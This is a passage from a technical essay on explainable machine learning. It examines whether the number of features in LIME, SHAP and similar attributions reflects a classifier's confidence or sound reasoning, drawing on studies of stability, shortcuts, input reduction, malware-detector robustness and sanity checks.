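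The evidence is much weaker for lower-ranked features. Replacing LIME's second and third features lowered the probability by only another 0.06 and 0.02. Those features may contribute little, or they may be redundant once the first has been replaced. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, so it gives little support to a claim that three features contributed to a prediction, let alone seven.

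All these figures come from one dataset and one random seed, and they measure only how well the explanation matches the classifier. In the study's more realistic setting, where the sites had different mixes of traffic, the classifier missed 84% of the spoofing attacks, and a faithful explanation does not make up for that.

### Inputs that could not occur

LIME, SHAP and deletion tests all run the classifier on altered inputs, some of which could never occur. SHAP commonly fills in unknown features with values from a *background*, a sample of other records. It may combine an age of 19 from one person with 30 years of employment from another. The training data contains no such person, but the classifier's output for this combination still affects the attributions.

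A related problem arises because programs often store a category as several yes-or-no columns. Altering these columns separately can create a loan applicant who both owns and rents the same home. Splitting one feature into several columns can also raise the number of features in the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* avoids both problems by altering the original features before the program converts them into columns.

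Another option is to fill in only values that fit the known ones, but this can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose the logit is $2x_1$, a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. For an input with both equal to 1, filling in each feature independently gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. If the filled-in values must fit the known ones, $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so each gets 0.5 and the number of features in the explanation rises from one to two.

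Deletion tests can also give misleading results. Rahnama and colleagues point out that replacing a feature with its average changes nothing if the input already has that value, however heavily the classifier relies on the feature. They also note that removing features can produce an input on which the classifier's output is no longer trustworthy. One remedy is to retrain the classifier without those features, but they object that nobody has shown that the retrained classifier works the same way as the original.

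### Explanations of models that are already sums

For most classifiers, nobody knows the right attributions. Rahnama and colleagues therefore tested LIME and SHAP on models that are sums of feature contributions, for which the right attributions seem obvious. They used linear regression on 20 datasets, and logistic regression and naive Bayes on 20 others. For the classifiers, they explained the logit so that the flattening of the probability curve could not affect the results.

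They ranked the features by the size of their actual contributions and compared this ranking with the one from each explanation. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. They regarded an average above 0.7 as good and one below 0.5 as a failure. The table gives the averages and splits the classification datasets by whether they contain any categories.

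| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression, numbers only | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, some categories | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes, numbers only | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Naive Bayes, some categories | 14 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

Both methods did well on linear regression. On classification data with categories, their feature rankings were almost unrelated to the model's own. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be trusted for high-stakes classification, and they think a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to succeed on complex ones.

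Part of the failure may come from using different baselines. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues multiply a feature's weight by its value, which measures its contribution from zero, whereas SHAP measures it from the feature's average. The two methods agree for numerical features that have been shifted to an average of zero, as most were in these experiments, but not for yes-or-no columns. In the kitchen reviews, the absence of "excellent" had a SHAP attribution of −0.11, but its weight times its value is 0. With a cut-off of 0.1, the word counts under SHAP but not under the other definition, although both calculations are correct.

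This would explain why the results were so much worse for data with categories. It might also explain why naive Bayes did worse than logistic regression even on data without categories, since the contributions in naive Bayes need not average zero. But it can't explain the results for logistic regression on one spam dataset, which has 58 numerical features and no categories. LIME's correlation there was 0.86, while SHAP's was only 0.22.

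When Rahnama and colleagues raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000, the average correlation fell sharply on two of the datasets they tested. Deletion tests did not reliably identify the better explanations. For naive Bayes on the HR dataset, LIME, SHAP and a third method all had the same deletion score, although their rank correlations with the model's contributions ranged from −0.28 to −0.08. A large drop after deletion, like the one in the intrusion study, therefore doesn't show that the rest of a ranking is right.

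### Running SHAP again

Sampling noise is easier to isolate, because a researcher can run the same method twice and compare the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does this for five kinds of classifier on four datasets about income, diabetes and credit. The main experiment keeps the trained classifier fixed and explains each test case five times, using a new background of 100 records each time, which gives ten pairs of explanations per case. A separate experiment retrains the classifier and keeps the background fixed. In that experiment, two different explanations can both be faithful, because the two versions of the classifier may use different features.

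Because the classifier stays the same, any disagreement must come from the explanation method. The table shows the share of pairs that disagreed for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Different top feature | Different set of top three features |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 49% |

The sizes of the attributions changed little. The study compares them with a benchmark that divides a fixed total among the features at random, and almost no pair of explanations differed by more than the benchmark. Someone who checked only the sizes would have called the explanations stable.

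The study compares predictions whose confidence is at least 0.9 to those between 0.5 and 0.6, and leaves out the rest. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more. But the rankings for confident predictions also varied, in some cases as much as rankings the researchers had shuffled. On Give Me Some Credit, the credit dataset mentioned earlier, the rankings could be less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

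The proposed reason is that the attributions of confident predictions can be small and close together. In Give Me Some Credit, for example, only 6.7% of borrowers got into serious payment difficulties, so the base value is probably close to 0.07. If the classifier gives a borrower a 0.02 probability of difficulties, it is 98% confident that there will be none, but the attributions of the ten features add up to only about −0.05 because the prediction is close to the base value. For an uncertain prediction of 0.50, they add up to about 0.43.

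Small gaps make rankings fragile. If two attributions differ by $g$ and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the probability that a run puts them in the wrong order is

$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

With an error of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 almost never leads to the wrong order. With a gap of 0.005, the order is wrong in 36% of runs, and two runs give different orders 46% of the time. This mechanism fits the study's results, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure the gaps within individual explanations.

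A larger background reduces the noise. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. But a larger background also takes longer to compute, and even with 100 records, explaining 9,000 cases once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

Summarizing the training data with 100 representative records, chosen by a clustering algorithm, and using them as SHAP's background takes less computation and makes repeated runs agree much more often. However, the features they agree on can differ from those SHAP selects using all the training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. Changing the background changes the starting point from which SHAP measures contributions, so stability gained this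 way isn't evidence that the list is the one the user wanted.

### Whether unstable rankings mean unstable counts

A feature count does not depend on which features are counted. If two features swap attributions between runs, the number above a cut-off and the effective number stay the same. Two attributions of 0.055 and 0.050 with an error of 0.01 will often change places, but with a cut-off of 0.02 both will count in nearly every run. With the same error and cut-off, attributions of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02 will keep a stable order, but the third feature will count in only half of the runs, so the count will vary between two and three.

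The attributions for one applicant in the German Credit dataset show both kinds of instability. An FT-Transformer classified the applicant as a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the range of attributions over five runs for six of the sixteen features.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 |
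| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 |

With a cut-off of 0.003, all six features count in every run. With a cut-off of 0.01, four always count and two only sometimes. With a cut-off of 0.03, every one of the six counts in some runs and not in others. The total count might still be fairly steady, because some attributions may rise when others fall, but the list behind it would not be. (This applicant is an unusually bad case. For the typical applicant in the dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.)

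Stable counts are therefore not evidence for step 2. The clearest example comes from a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features. The researchers set SHAP to report ten features, so the count was ten in every run. But the average overlap between the sets from different runs was only 0.34 to 0.36, or about five shared features out of ten.

### When the count follows the dataset

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared explanations across 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They used LIME, SHAP and feature ablation to explain logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based classifier. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. For each explanation, they computed the entropy of the attribution shares. The exponential of this entropy is the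 effective number of features.

Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features in the dataset. Their measures of faithfulness and stability were also related to the number of features, but less strongly. Entropy tended to be higher for more accurate classifiers, and they suspect that this too reflects the number of features. Pooling predictions from several datasets could therefore make better classifiers appear to have longer explanations merely because some datasets have more columns. This can't happen within a single dataset, where every row has the same columns.

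The explanation method also made a large difference. The next table shows the average entropy for one group of predictions that all three classifiers got wrong, even though the classifiers were highly accurate overall.

| Method | Average entropy | Corresponding effective number |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.22 | 185 |
| LIME | 4.97 | 144 |
| Feature ablation | 2.57 | 13 |

The predictions and classifiers are the same in each row, so at most one of these figures could be the number of features the classifiers used. The dataset with 1,776 features probably raises the first two figures, since an explanation with 150 features can't have an entropy above 5.01. For LIME and SHAP, Pereira and colleagues used 200 altered copies per explanation, which is too few to determine 1,776 coefficients separately, and many small errors would inflate the effective number.

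Feature ablation scored highest on Pereira and colleagues' main measure of faithfulness, often between 0.98 and 1. They acknowledge that the measure favours this method, because both alter features and record how the output changes. LIME had the most erratic faithfulness scores, yet its explanations generally changed least when the researchers slightly altered the input. They attribute the erratic scores to the size of the neighbourhood from which LIME draws its copies. A very small neighbourhood may contain too little information about the classifier, while a large one is no longer local.

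### The case for rough rankings

LIME and SHAP are still useful despite these results. Almohammadi and colleagues recommend reading LIME's weights as approximate rankings and using SHAP as the main explanation. Their deletion test supports this, at least for the top feature. A rough ranking is often enough to find a fault in a classifier. Someone who sees "Posting" and "Host" near the top of an explanation for a post about atheism has reason to suspect a fault, whether the words' attributions are 0.10 or 0.20. Users can also avoid some of the noise. SHAP can be exact for a given background on tree-based classifiers, and users can average several runs on other classifiers.

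An approximate ranking is not enough for step 2, however, because the count depends on the sizes of the attributions. Suppose the correct attributions are 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.06, and a poorly fitting linear model halves each of them. The ranking is still correct, but with a cut-off of 0.05 the count falls from four to two. This error would not change the effective number, since each feature's share of the total stays the same, but many small errors on irrelevant features would.

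## When many features are not good reasons

Step 3 of the argument, that each additional feature is more evidence, can fail even if the explanation is faithful and every feature it lists contributed to the prediction. Several features may record the same fact, and that fact may be a poor reason for the prediction.

### Six measurements of one hospital

In an invented example, a classifier labels chest scans as diseased or healthy using six measurements: brightness, contrast, noise, border width, pixel spacing and the position of a metal marker. None of these concerns the lungs, and they vary only because the scans come from two hospitals with different scanners. Each measurement is +1 for a scan from Hospital A and −1 for a scan from Hospital B, each has a weight of 0.5, and the bias is zero.

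Every scan from Hospital A gets a logit of 3.0, so the classifier labels it diseased with a confidence of 0.953. If half of all scans come from each hospital, every measurement averages zero and has an attribution of 0.5. The explanation lists six features and is faithful, because the classifier adds up these six numbers.

The confidence may even be right. Suppose Hospital A treats severe cases, so that 95.3% of its scans show disease, compared with 4.7% at Hospital B. The classifier is then well calibrated and labels 95.3% of the scans correctly. Training fitted the six weights together, so the classifier does not count the same evidence several times, as naive Bayes would. The problem is that it relies on the hospital, which is a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but is not a sound reason for it. If Hospital A starts screening the general public and only 10% of its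 new scans show disease, the classifier will still label all of them diseased with a confidence of 0.953, and 90% of those labels will be wrong.

The six measurements are still only one piece of evidence. Any one of them reveals the hospital, which raises the odds of disease from even to about 20 to 1, a weight of 3.0. The other five are copies and add nothing, but the explanation divides the 3.0 equally among all six.

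The number of features also depends on how the classifier was trained. A classifier with a weight of 3.0 on brightness and zero on everything else would give every scan from the two hospitals the same logit as before, with a feature count of one. Many training methods penalize the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 9 for the single weight and 1.5 for the six equal ones, so these methods would produce the six. A different penalty could produce the single weight and leave the predictions for these scans unchanged.

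### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP can fill in unknown features with values chosen independently of the known features or with values consistent with them, and this choice determines how it divides credit among correlated features.

Filling in the unknown measurements independently of the known ones gives the classifier with six equal weights six attributions of 0.5, and the classifier that uses only brightness one attribution of 3.0. If the filled-in values instead fit the known ones, the first measurement to become known determines the other five and adds the whole 3.0. Each measurement comes first in one sixth of the possible orders, so both classifiers get six attributions of 0.5.

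Partly correlated features also share credit. Suppose the classifier uses only brightness, with a weight of 3.0, and contrast agrees with brightness in 90% of scans. For a scan where both are +1, the calculation has two orders:

| Order | Added by brightness | Added by contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness first | 3.0 | 0 |
| Contrast first | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Contrast gets two fifths of the credit although the classifier doesn't use it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the credit is meant to measure. Contrast carries information about what the classifier will predict, but changing a scan's contrast would not change the prediction.

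Sharing can also hide how much a shortcut matters. Suppose the classifier with six equal weights also uses a sound feature with a weight of 1.0, a shadow on the lung, which is +1 if present and −1 if absent. Half of all scans show a shadow, so with independent filling its attribution is 1.0 for a scan that has one. For a scan from Hospital A with a shadow, the explanation lists the shadow first, followed by six measurements at 0.5 each. A doctor who looks only at the top of the list would be reassured. But the hospital decides the class every time, since the logit is still 2.0 for a scan from Hospital A without a shadow and −2.0 for a scan from Hospital B with one. Treating the six measurements as one feature would give it an attribution of 3.0 and put it first, but someone would have to know that they belong together.

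### One decisive test

Conversely, a single feature can be a good reason for high confidence. Suppose one patient in ten has an infection, and a laboratory test is positive for 99% of infected patients and 0.1% of the others. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 990, so the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.991. A classifier that uses this test correctly has a bias of −2.2 and adds 6.9 to the logit for a positive result, and its explanation lists only that feature.

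The test is very strong evidence. In the earlier example of the doctor, each symptom doubled the odds of flu, so it would take about ten symptoms to match the test. Adding one symptom to a positive test would only raise the probability of flu from 0.991 to 0.995, so a classifier that ignored the symptom would lose little accuracy.

The next table compares the scan, the test, and a patient with no test result but four symptoms, each of which doubles the odds given the others. A feature counts if its attribution on the logit scale exceeds 0.3.

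| | Scan from Hospital A | Positive laboratory test | Four symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.953 | 0.991 | 0.64 |
| Feature count | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate pieces of evidence | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound reasons | No | Yes | Yes |

An explanation that lists few features is not necessarily a bad one. In a clinic where some patients have a positive test and others have only symptoms, a good classifier would be more confident about the patients with a positive test, even though their explanations list fewer features.

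A single test can be wrong because the laboratory mixed up two samples, and the 0.1% should already include this risk. If mix-ups make false positives more common, the test should get a smaller weight, and a well-calibrated classifier will be less confident. Further features help only if they can be right when the test is wrong, whereas a second reading of the same mixed-up sample would repeat the error.

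### Removing words until the prediction changes

In texts, too, the words that keep a prediction in place may not be reasons for it. In 2018, Feng, Wallace and colleagues, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with a procedure called *input reduction*. It starts with the importance of each word $x_i$ in a text $x$ with predicted label $y$:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

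Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the $i$-th word. The procedure removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues also explored several removal orders at once to find even shorter texts. The remaining words form a small sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest.

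They applied it to three neural networks that predate today's large language models. One answered questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph (SQuAD), one judged whether a second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it (SNLI), and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

| Task | Average number of words left | Human accuracy on full inputs | Human accuracy on reduced inputs |
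|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI (average of three classes) | 1.5 | 69.3% | 47.0% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD accuracies include partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The networks had answered all the examples in the human tests correctly and, by design, gave the same answers to the reduced versions. Their confidence dropped slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced text next to an equally long one made of randomly chosen words. People preferred the reduced text only about half the time, except on VQA, where they preferred it 62% of the time.

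Redundancy can't explain all of this. If a review praises a blender three times, two of the compliments can be removed and the third is still a good reason to call the review positive. But one question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph named a different place for each of the two teams. The procedure first removed "Broncos". The question no longer identified a team, yet the network's confidence hardly changed. It fell sharply only when the question had been reduced to "did practice Super ?". Carter and colleagues later found similar behaviour in image networks, which stayed confident when given only a few scattered pixels.

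Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Training had taught the networks to give high probabilities to the right answers for normal inputs, but never to be uncertain about meaningless ones. They therefore trained the networks further to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\bigl(f(y\mid\tilde x)\bigr)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to normal inputs. The second rewards high entropy $H$, meaning uncertainty, on the reduced inputs $\tilde x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the average reduced question on SQuAD had 5.0 words instead of 2.3. One reduced question, for example, changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Human accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%, while the network's accuracy on normal questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Training can therefore more than double the number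 of words needed for a prediction with little effect on accuracy.

### What later work found

Two years later, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the procedure with BERT and XLNet, two networks pretrained on large amounts of general text. Other researchers had found such networks better calibrated, so Longpre and colleagues expected the reduced questions to be longer and more sensible. Across six collections of questions, the average length was still only 1.1 to 2.7 words. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident with the reduced question than with the original in 85% of cases. The most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty one, which occurred in 40% of cases.

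Longpre and colleagues argue against a popular explanation, that the networks had learned quirks of a particular dataset. Networks trained on different datasets tended to keep the same words more often than chance would predict. A network trained on one dataset also answered reduced questions from another much better than randomly shortened ones. On average, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap in performance between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Guessing from the paragraph alone can't explain this, since the randomly shortened questions came with the same paragraphs.

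Longpre and colleagues also trained BERT to be uncertain about the reduced questions, using much the same method as Feng and colleagues. People could answer 43.5% of the new remnants, up from 32.0%. But BERT's average score on other datasets fell by 2.7 points, and its score on questions with misleading sentences added to the paragraph fell by 0.6 points. The effects varied a lot between datasets. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some remnants may contain useful, general signals that people can't interpret.

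This weakens the case for inferring that the network uses a shortcut when people see no reason for its prediction. Step 3 still fails, because a prediction that stays just as confident with only one or two words left doesn't depend on accumulating evidence from the rest of the question. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) instead uses input reduction to collect material for finding shortcuts. It masks words until the prediction changes and keeps the last version that still received the original prediction.

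The closest work on recent language models shortens instructions. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, gave six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They then deleted as much of the example as they could while the models still produced the same formulas for two test cases. On average, they could delete 65.3% of the characters, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%, and they could delete the most for two of the largest models. The shortened examples mostly kept the labels and formulas that defined the required format, and lost the ordinary prose. This evidence is limited because the models were given a shortened format to copy rather than a shortened question to answer, the study used only two test cases, and it did not compare the models' confidence before and after the deletions.

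### Evenly spread attributions and resistance to attack

Relying on many features can still be useful. An attacker can often change only a few features, so a classifier should be harder to fool if no single feature has much influence. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether how evenly an explanation spreads influence across features indicates how well a detector of malicious phone apps resists such attacks.

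The detectors represent each app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. Melis and colleagues trained five kinds of detector: a standard linear support vector machine (SVM), a secured version called Sec-SVM, a nonlinear SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. One dataset had 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the other had 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016.

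The simulated attacker knows the detector and adds features to a malicious app until it looks harmless. The attacker removes nothing, because that could break the app. For each size of attack, Melis and colleagues calculated the average of $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the detector's loss on the altered apps. This average is close to 1 if the detector still classifies the apps as malware with high confidence, and close to 0 if it classifies them as harmless with high confidence. Their overall measure of robustness is the mean of these averages across attack sizes.

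They measured evenness in two ways. If $F(k)$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the $k$ largest of $m$ attributions, the measures are

$$\mathcal E_1=\frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(k)\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal E_2=\frac1m\cdot\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\max_i|\phi_i|}$$

Both equal 1 when all attributions are the same size, as in Document B from the earlier example, which has eight attributions of 0.5. For Document A, with attributions of 3.2, 0.4 and 0.4, they are 0.30 and 0.42. Like the normalized entropy, they are not feature counts.

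The table shows the correlation between $\mathcal E_1$ and robustness across malicious apps. The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up a feature's effect along a path from an empty input to the actual one. For a linear detector, the attribution of a feature that is present is the feature's weight.

| Detector | Older apps | Newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
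| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

All the correlations are positive, but they are weaker for the newer apps, except with the nonlinear SVM. Melis and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 throughout the newer dataset, although some of their figures for ridge regression are significant only at the 0.1 level. The correlations also depend on the attribution method. With the plain gradient instead of Integrated Gradients, the correlation for the nonlinear SVM was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones.

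It is less clear that evenness causes the robustness. Documents A and B both have a logit of 2.8, although B's attributions are far more even. An attacker who can only add words with a weight of −2.5 needs two of them in either case. In a linear detector, an added feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the app contains. Differences in robustness between apps must therefore come mostly from their starting scores, and partly from which harmless-looking features they already have. The correlations for the four linear detectors may arise largely because malicious apps with more even attributions tend to start with higher scores. This would resemble step 1, with evenness in place of the feature count. Melis and colleagues do not report how evenness relates to the starting scores.

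The case for breadth is stronger when comparing detectors. Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight, typically to 0.25 in these experiments. An attacker must then add at least 20 features to cancel a score of 5, whereas two would be enough if the detector had harmless-looking features with weights of −2.5. In the experiments, fooling Sec-SVM took more than 20 added features on average, though its detection rate on unaltered apps was slightly lower.

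These results bear on whether predictions stay correct when an opponent makes a few changes. They do not show that the explanation is faithful or stable, or that the reasons are sound. The hospital classifier's six attributions, for example, are perfectly even, so someone altering the measurements one at a time has to change four of them to reverse the prediction. If all the weight were on brightness, one change would be enough. The even version is harder to tamper with, but both versions fail in the same way when Hospital A starts screening healthy people.

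### How people respond to more reasons

A longer list of features may persuade readers even when every feature reflects the same fact. Few experiments have varied the amount of explanation and compared people's trust with the accuracy of the predictions. The medical user study mentioned earlier did, and found that people tended to be more confident in wrong outputs when they were given more explanation.

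Older psychological research suggests the same thing. *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2018) cites experiments in which longer explanations, or ones with irrelevant statements added, influenced people's judgements. The effect was smaller among educated people and experts but did not disappear.

Löfström and colleagues also showed explanations of a classifier of Swedish news articles to three senior media researchers and three people from a media company. The responses suggested that an explanation could persuade even experts that a wrong prediction was right, though six participants are too few to estimate how often this happens. The explanations listed up to ten words per class, but only words whose removal changed the probability by at least 0.01. Some very confident predictions had very few words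 above this cut-off for one of the classes, probably because of saturation. Someone who expects confident predictions to have long lists would have trusted these less, only because the explanations measured changes in probability.

Explanations may also do little to help people decide when to follow a prediction. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a classifier. Showing the classifier's prediction and confidence was enough to improve their accuracy, while explanations improved their understanding of the classifier. Papantonis and Belle also warn against treating agreement with a classifier as trust, since people may follow it because they have no idea of the answer, or agree with it by coincidence.

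In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) examined which properties of an explanation people respond to. They held two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. For part of each game, a team gave its own answer, then saw two systems' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then made a final choice. The systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

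Gor and colleagues measured 57 properties of each explanation. They tested how well each property alone predicted whether the system's answer was correct and which of the two explanations the team would choose.

| Best predictors of a correct answer | Best predictors of the team's choice |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the question (76%) | Quotation marks (70%) |
| Citing specific clues as evidence (74%) | Similarity in meaning to the question (66%) |
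| Coherent reasoning (72%) | Words shared with the question (63%) |

Citing specific clues was the only property near the top of both rankings. Quotation marks and shared words attracted players much more than they indicated a correct answer. Gor and colleagues also conclude that longer explanations are not necessarily better.

These results call for caution, partly because always guessing "correct" would already do fairly well, since the systems were right about 59% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings of the explanations for understanding and coherence may partly reflect whether it would have given the same answer. The study was observational, so players may have liked something else that tended to appear with quotation marks. The explanations were also written text rather than lists of attributions, so their length is only loosely comparable to a feature count.

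The explanations rarely seemed decisive. Recordings of the teams' discussions suggested that when they revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the systems in 54.8% of cases and on an explanation in only 4.4%. Teams could also be misled when a system agreed with them. In 31 cases, one system repeated a team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all the cases in which they were initially wrong and a correct answer was available. They seem to have treated the repeated answer as additional evidence, although a system can easily make the same mistake as a person.

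## Tests that separate a signal from an artefact

If a classifier's confidence rises with the feature count, several tests can help explain why. Most involve changing one thing, such as the counting rule or the training data, and checking whether the relation persists. The most important test is whether the count still predicts correctness among predictions with the same confidence.

### Changing the count, the scale and the model

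The easiest test is to recalculate the correlation with other counting rules, cut-offs, baselines and output scales. For the four documents with 3 to 12 words, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to −0.88, although the classifier and its predictions never changed. A relation that appears at only one cut-off, or only on the logit scale, is a product of that choice. If it appears under several rules, its significance depends on which rules they are. Agreement between additive attributions on the logit scale and removal sets is expected, because both depend directly on the logit. A relation found with ordinary sufficient sets would be more informative, because those sets do not depend directly on the logit.

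*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) offers another rule to try, in which the user sets an error rate in advance instead of a cut-off. The rule starts from the attributions and selects the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction while keeping the explanation's error within that rate.

Recalibration by temperature scaling also changes the output scale. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) found in *Calibrate to Interpret* that explanations of image classifiers are sensitive to recalibration, and recommend calibrating a network before explaining it. Suppose temperature scaling divides the logit of the twelve-word document by 2. Each word's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the number of words above a cut-off of 0.3 falls from 12 to 0, while the effective number stays at 12.

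Changing the baseline tests what a relation between confidence and feature count means, as well as whether it is robust. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. They show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A relation that holds for one baseline but not another therefore describes that particular comparison, not the classifier's evidence in general.

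Another test is to repeat the analysis with a different kind of classifier. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets that models that make identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same kind, but not between models of different kinds. If a tree-based and a linear classifier make the same predictions but only one shows a relation between confidence and the number of features, that relation can't be a sign that the predictions are well founded.

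### Comparing similar inputs

Input length and predicted class can each affect both the feature count and the confidence, so the next test compares only inputs that match in length and class. If the relation disappears, differences in length or class produced it.

If the relation holds among documents of the same length, length does not fully explain it, but the arithmetic of adding up weights still could. Among twelve-word documents, some may have three words with a weight of 0.5 and others nine, with zero weights for the rest. The number of nonzero weights then determines the logit.

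*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when language models write out their reasoning step by step, incorrect chains are typically longer than correct ones. A count that grows with the length of the reasoning would therefore tend to be higher for wrong answers.

### Models that have learned nothing

A relation that also appears in a useless classifier can't show that a classifier reasons well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests that compare a trained image classifier's explanations with those of a useless one. One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of them. It can do this only by memorizing the labels, so on new images it is no better than guessing. If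 its explanations resemble those of the properly trained network, the explanations do not depend on what the network learned about the task.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in that study fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two that failed.

For feature counts, the test compares a classifier's correlation between count and confidence with the correlation that random weights produce. When the weights are coin flips of +0.5 or −0.5, as in the earlier example, and there are equal numbers of documents with 3, 5, 8 and 12 words, the correlation pooled over all possible coin flips is 0.21. A correlation of about 0.2 in a real classifier of this kind would therefore be no evidence that it had learned anything. On the same documents, a classifier with a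 weight of +0.5 for every word and a bias of zero has a correlation of 0.89, well above that baseline, so it passes the test. But its correlation still comes from adding up equal weights, so passing rules out only one kind of artefact.

Failing to find a correlation in the random model can also mislead, because a network with random weights may assign nearly the same confidence to every input, which leaves little variation for the feature count to correlate with. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomization depend on the data distribution, and that guided backpropagation passed when the tests used purpose-built tasks.

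### Copied features and planted shortcuts

Another test adds exact copies of a feature to the data and retrains the classifier. The copies contain no new information, so the number of features in the explanation should not change if it measures evidence.

Suppose half of all inputs contain one strong cue with a weight of 3.0, and the other half contain two weak cues with weights of 0.5 each. With a bias of zero, the confidences are 0.953 and 0.731 and the feature counts are 1 and 2, so the correlation is −1. Someone then adds three copies of the strong cue. If training spreads its weight evenly, each of the four columns gets 0.75. The confidences stay the same, but the counts are now 4 and 2, so the correlation is +1.

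The result depends on the classifier. Naive Bayes would raise both the count and the confidence, because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. A training method that puts all the weight on one column would change neither.

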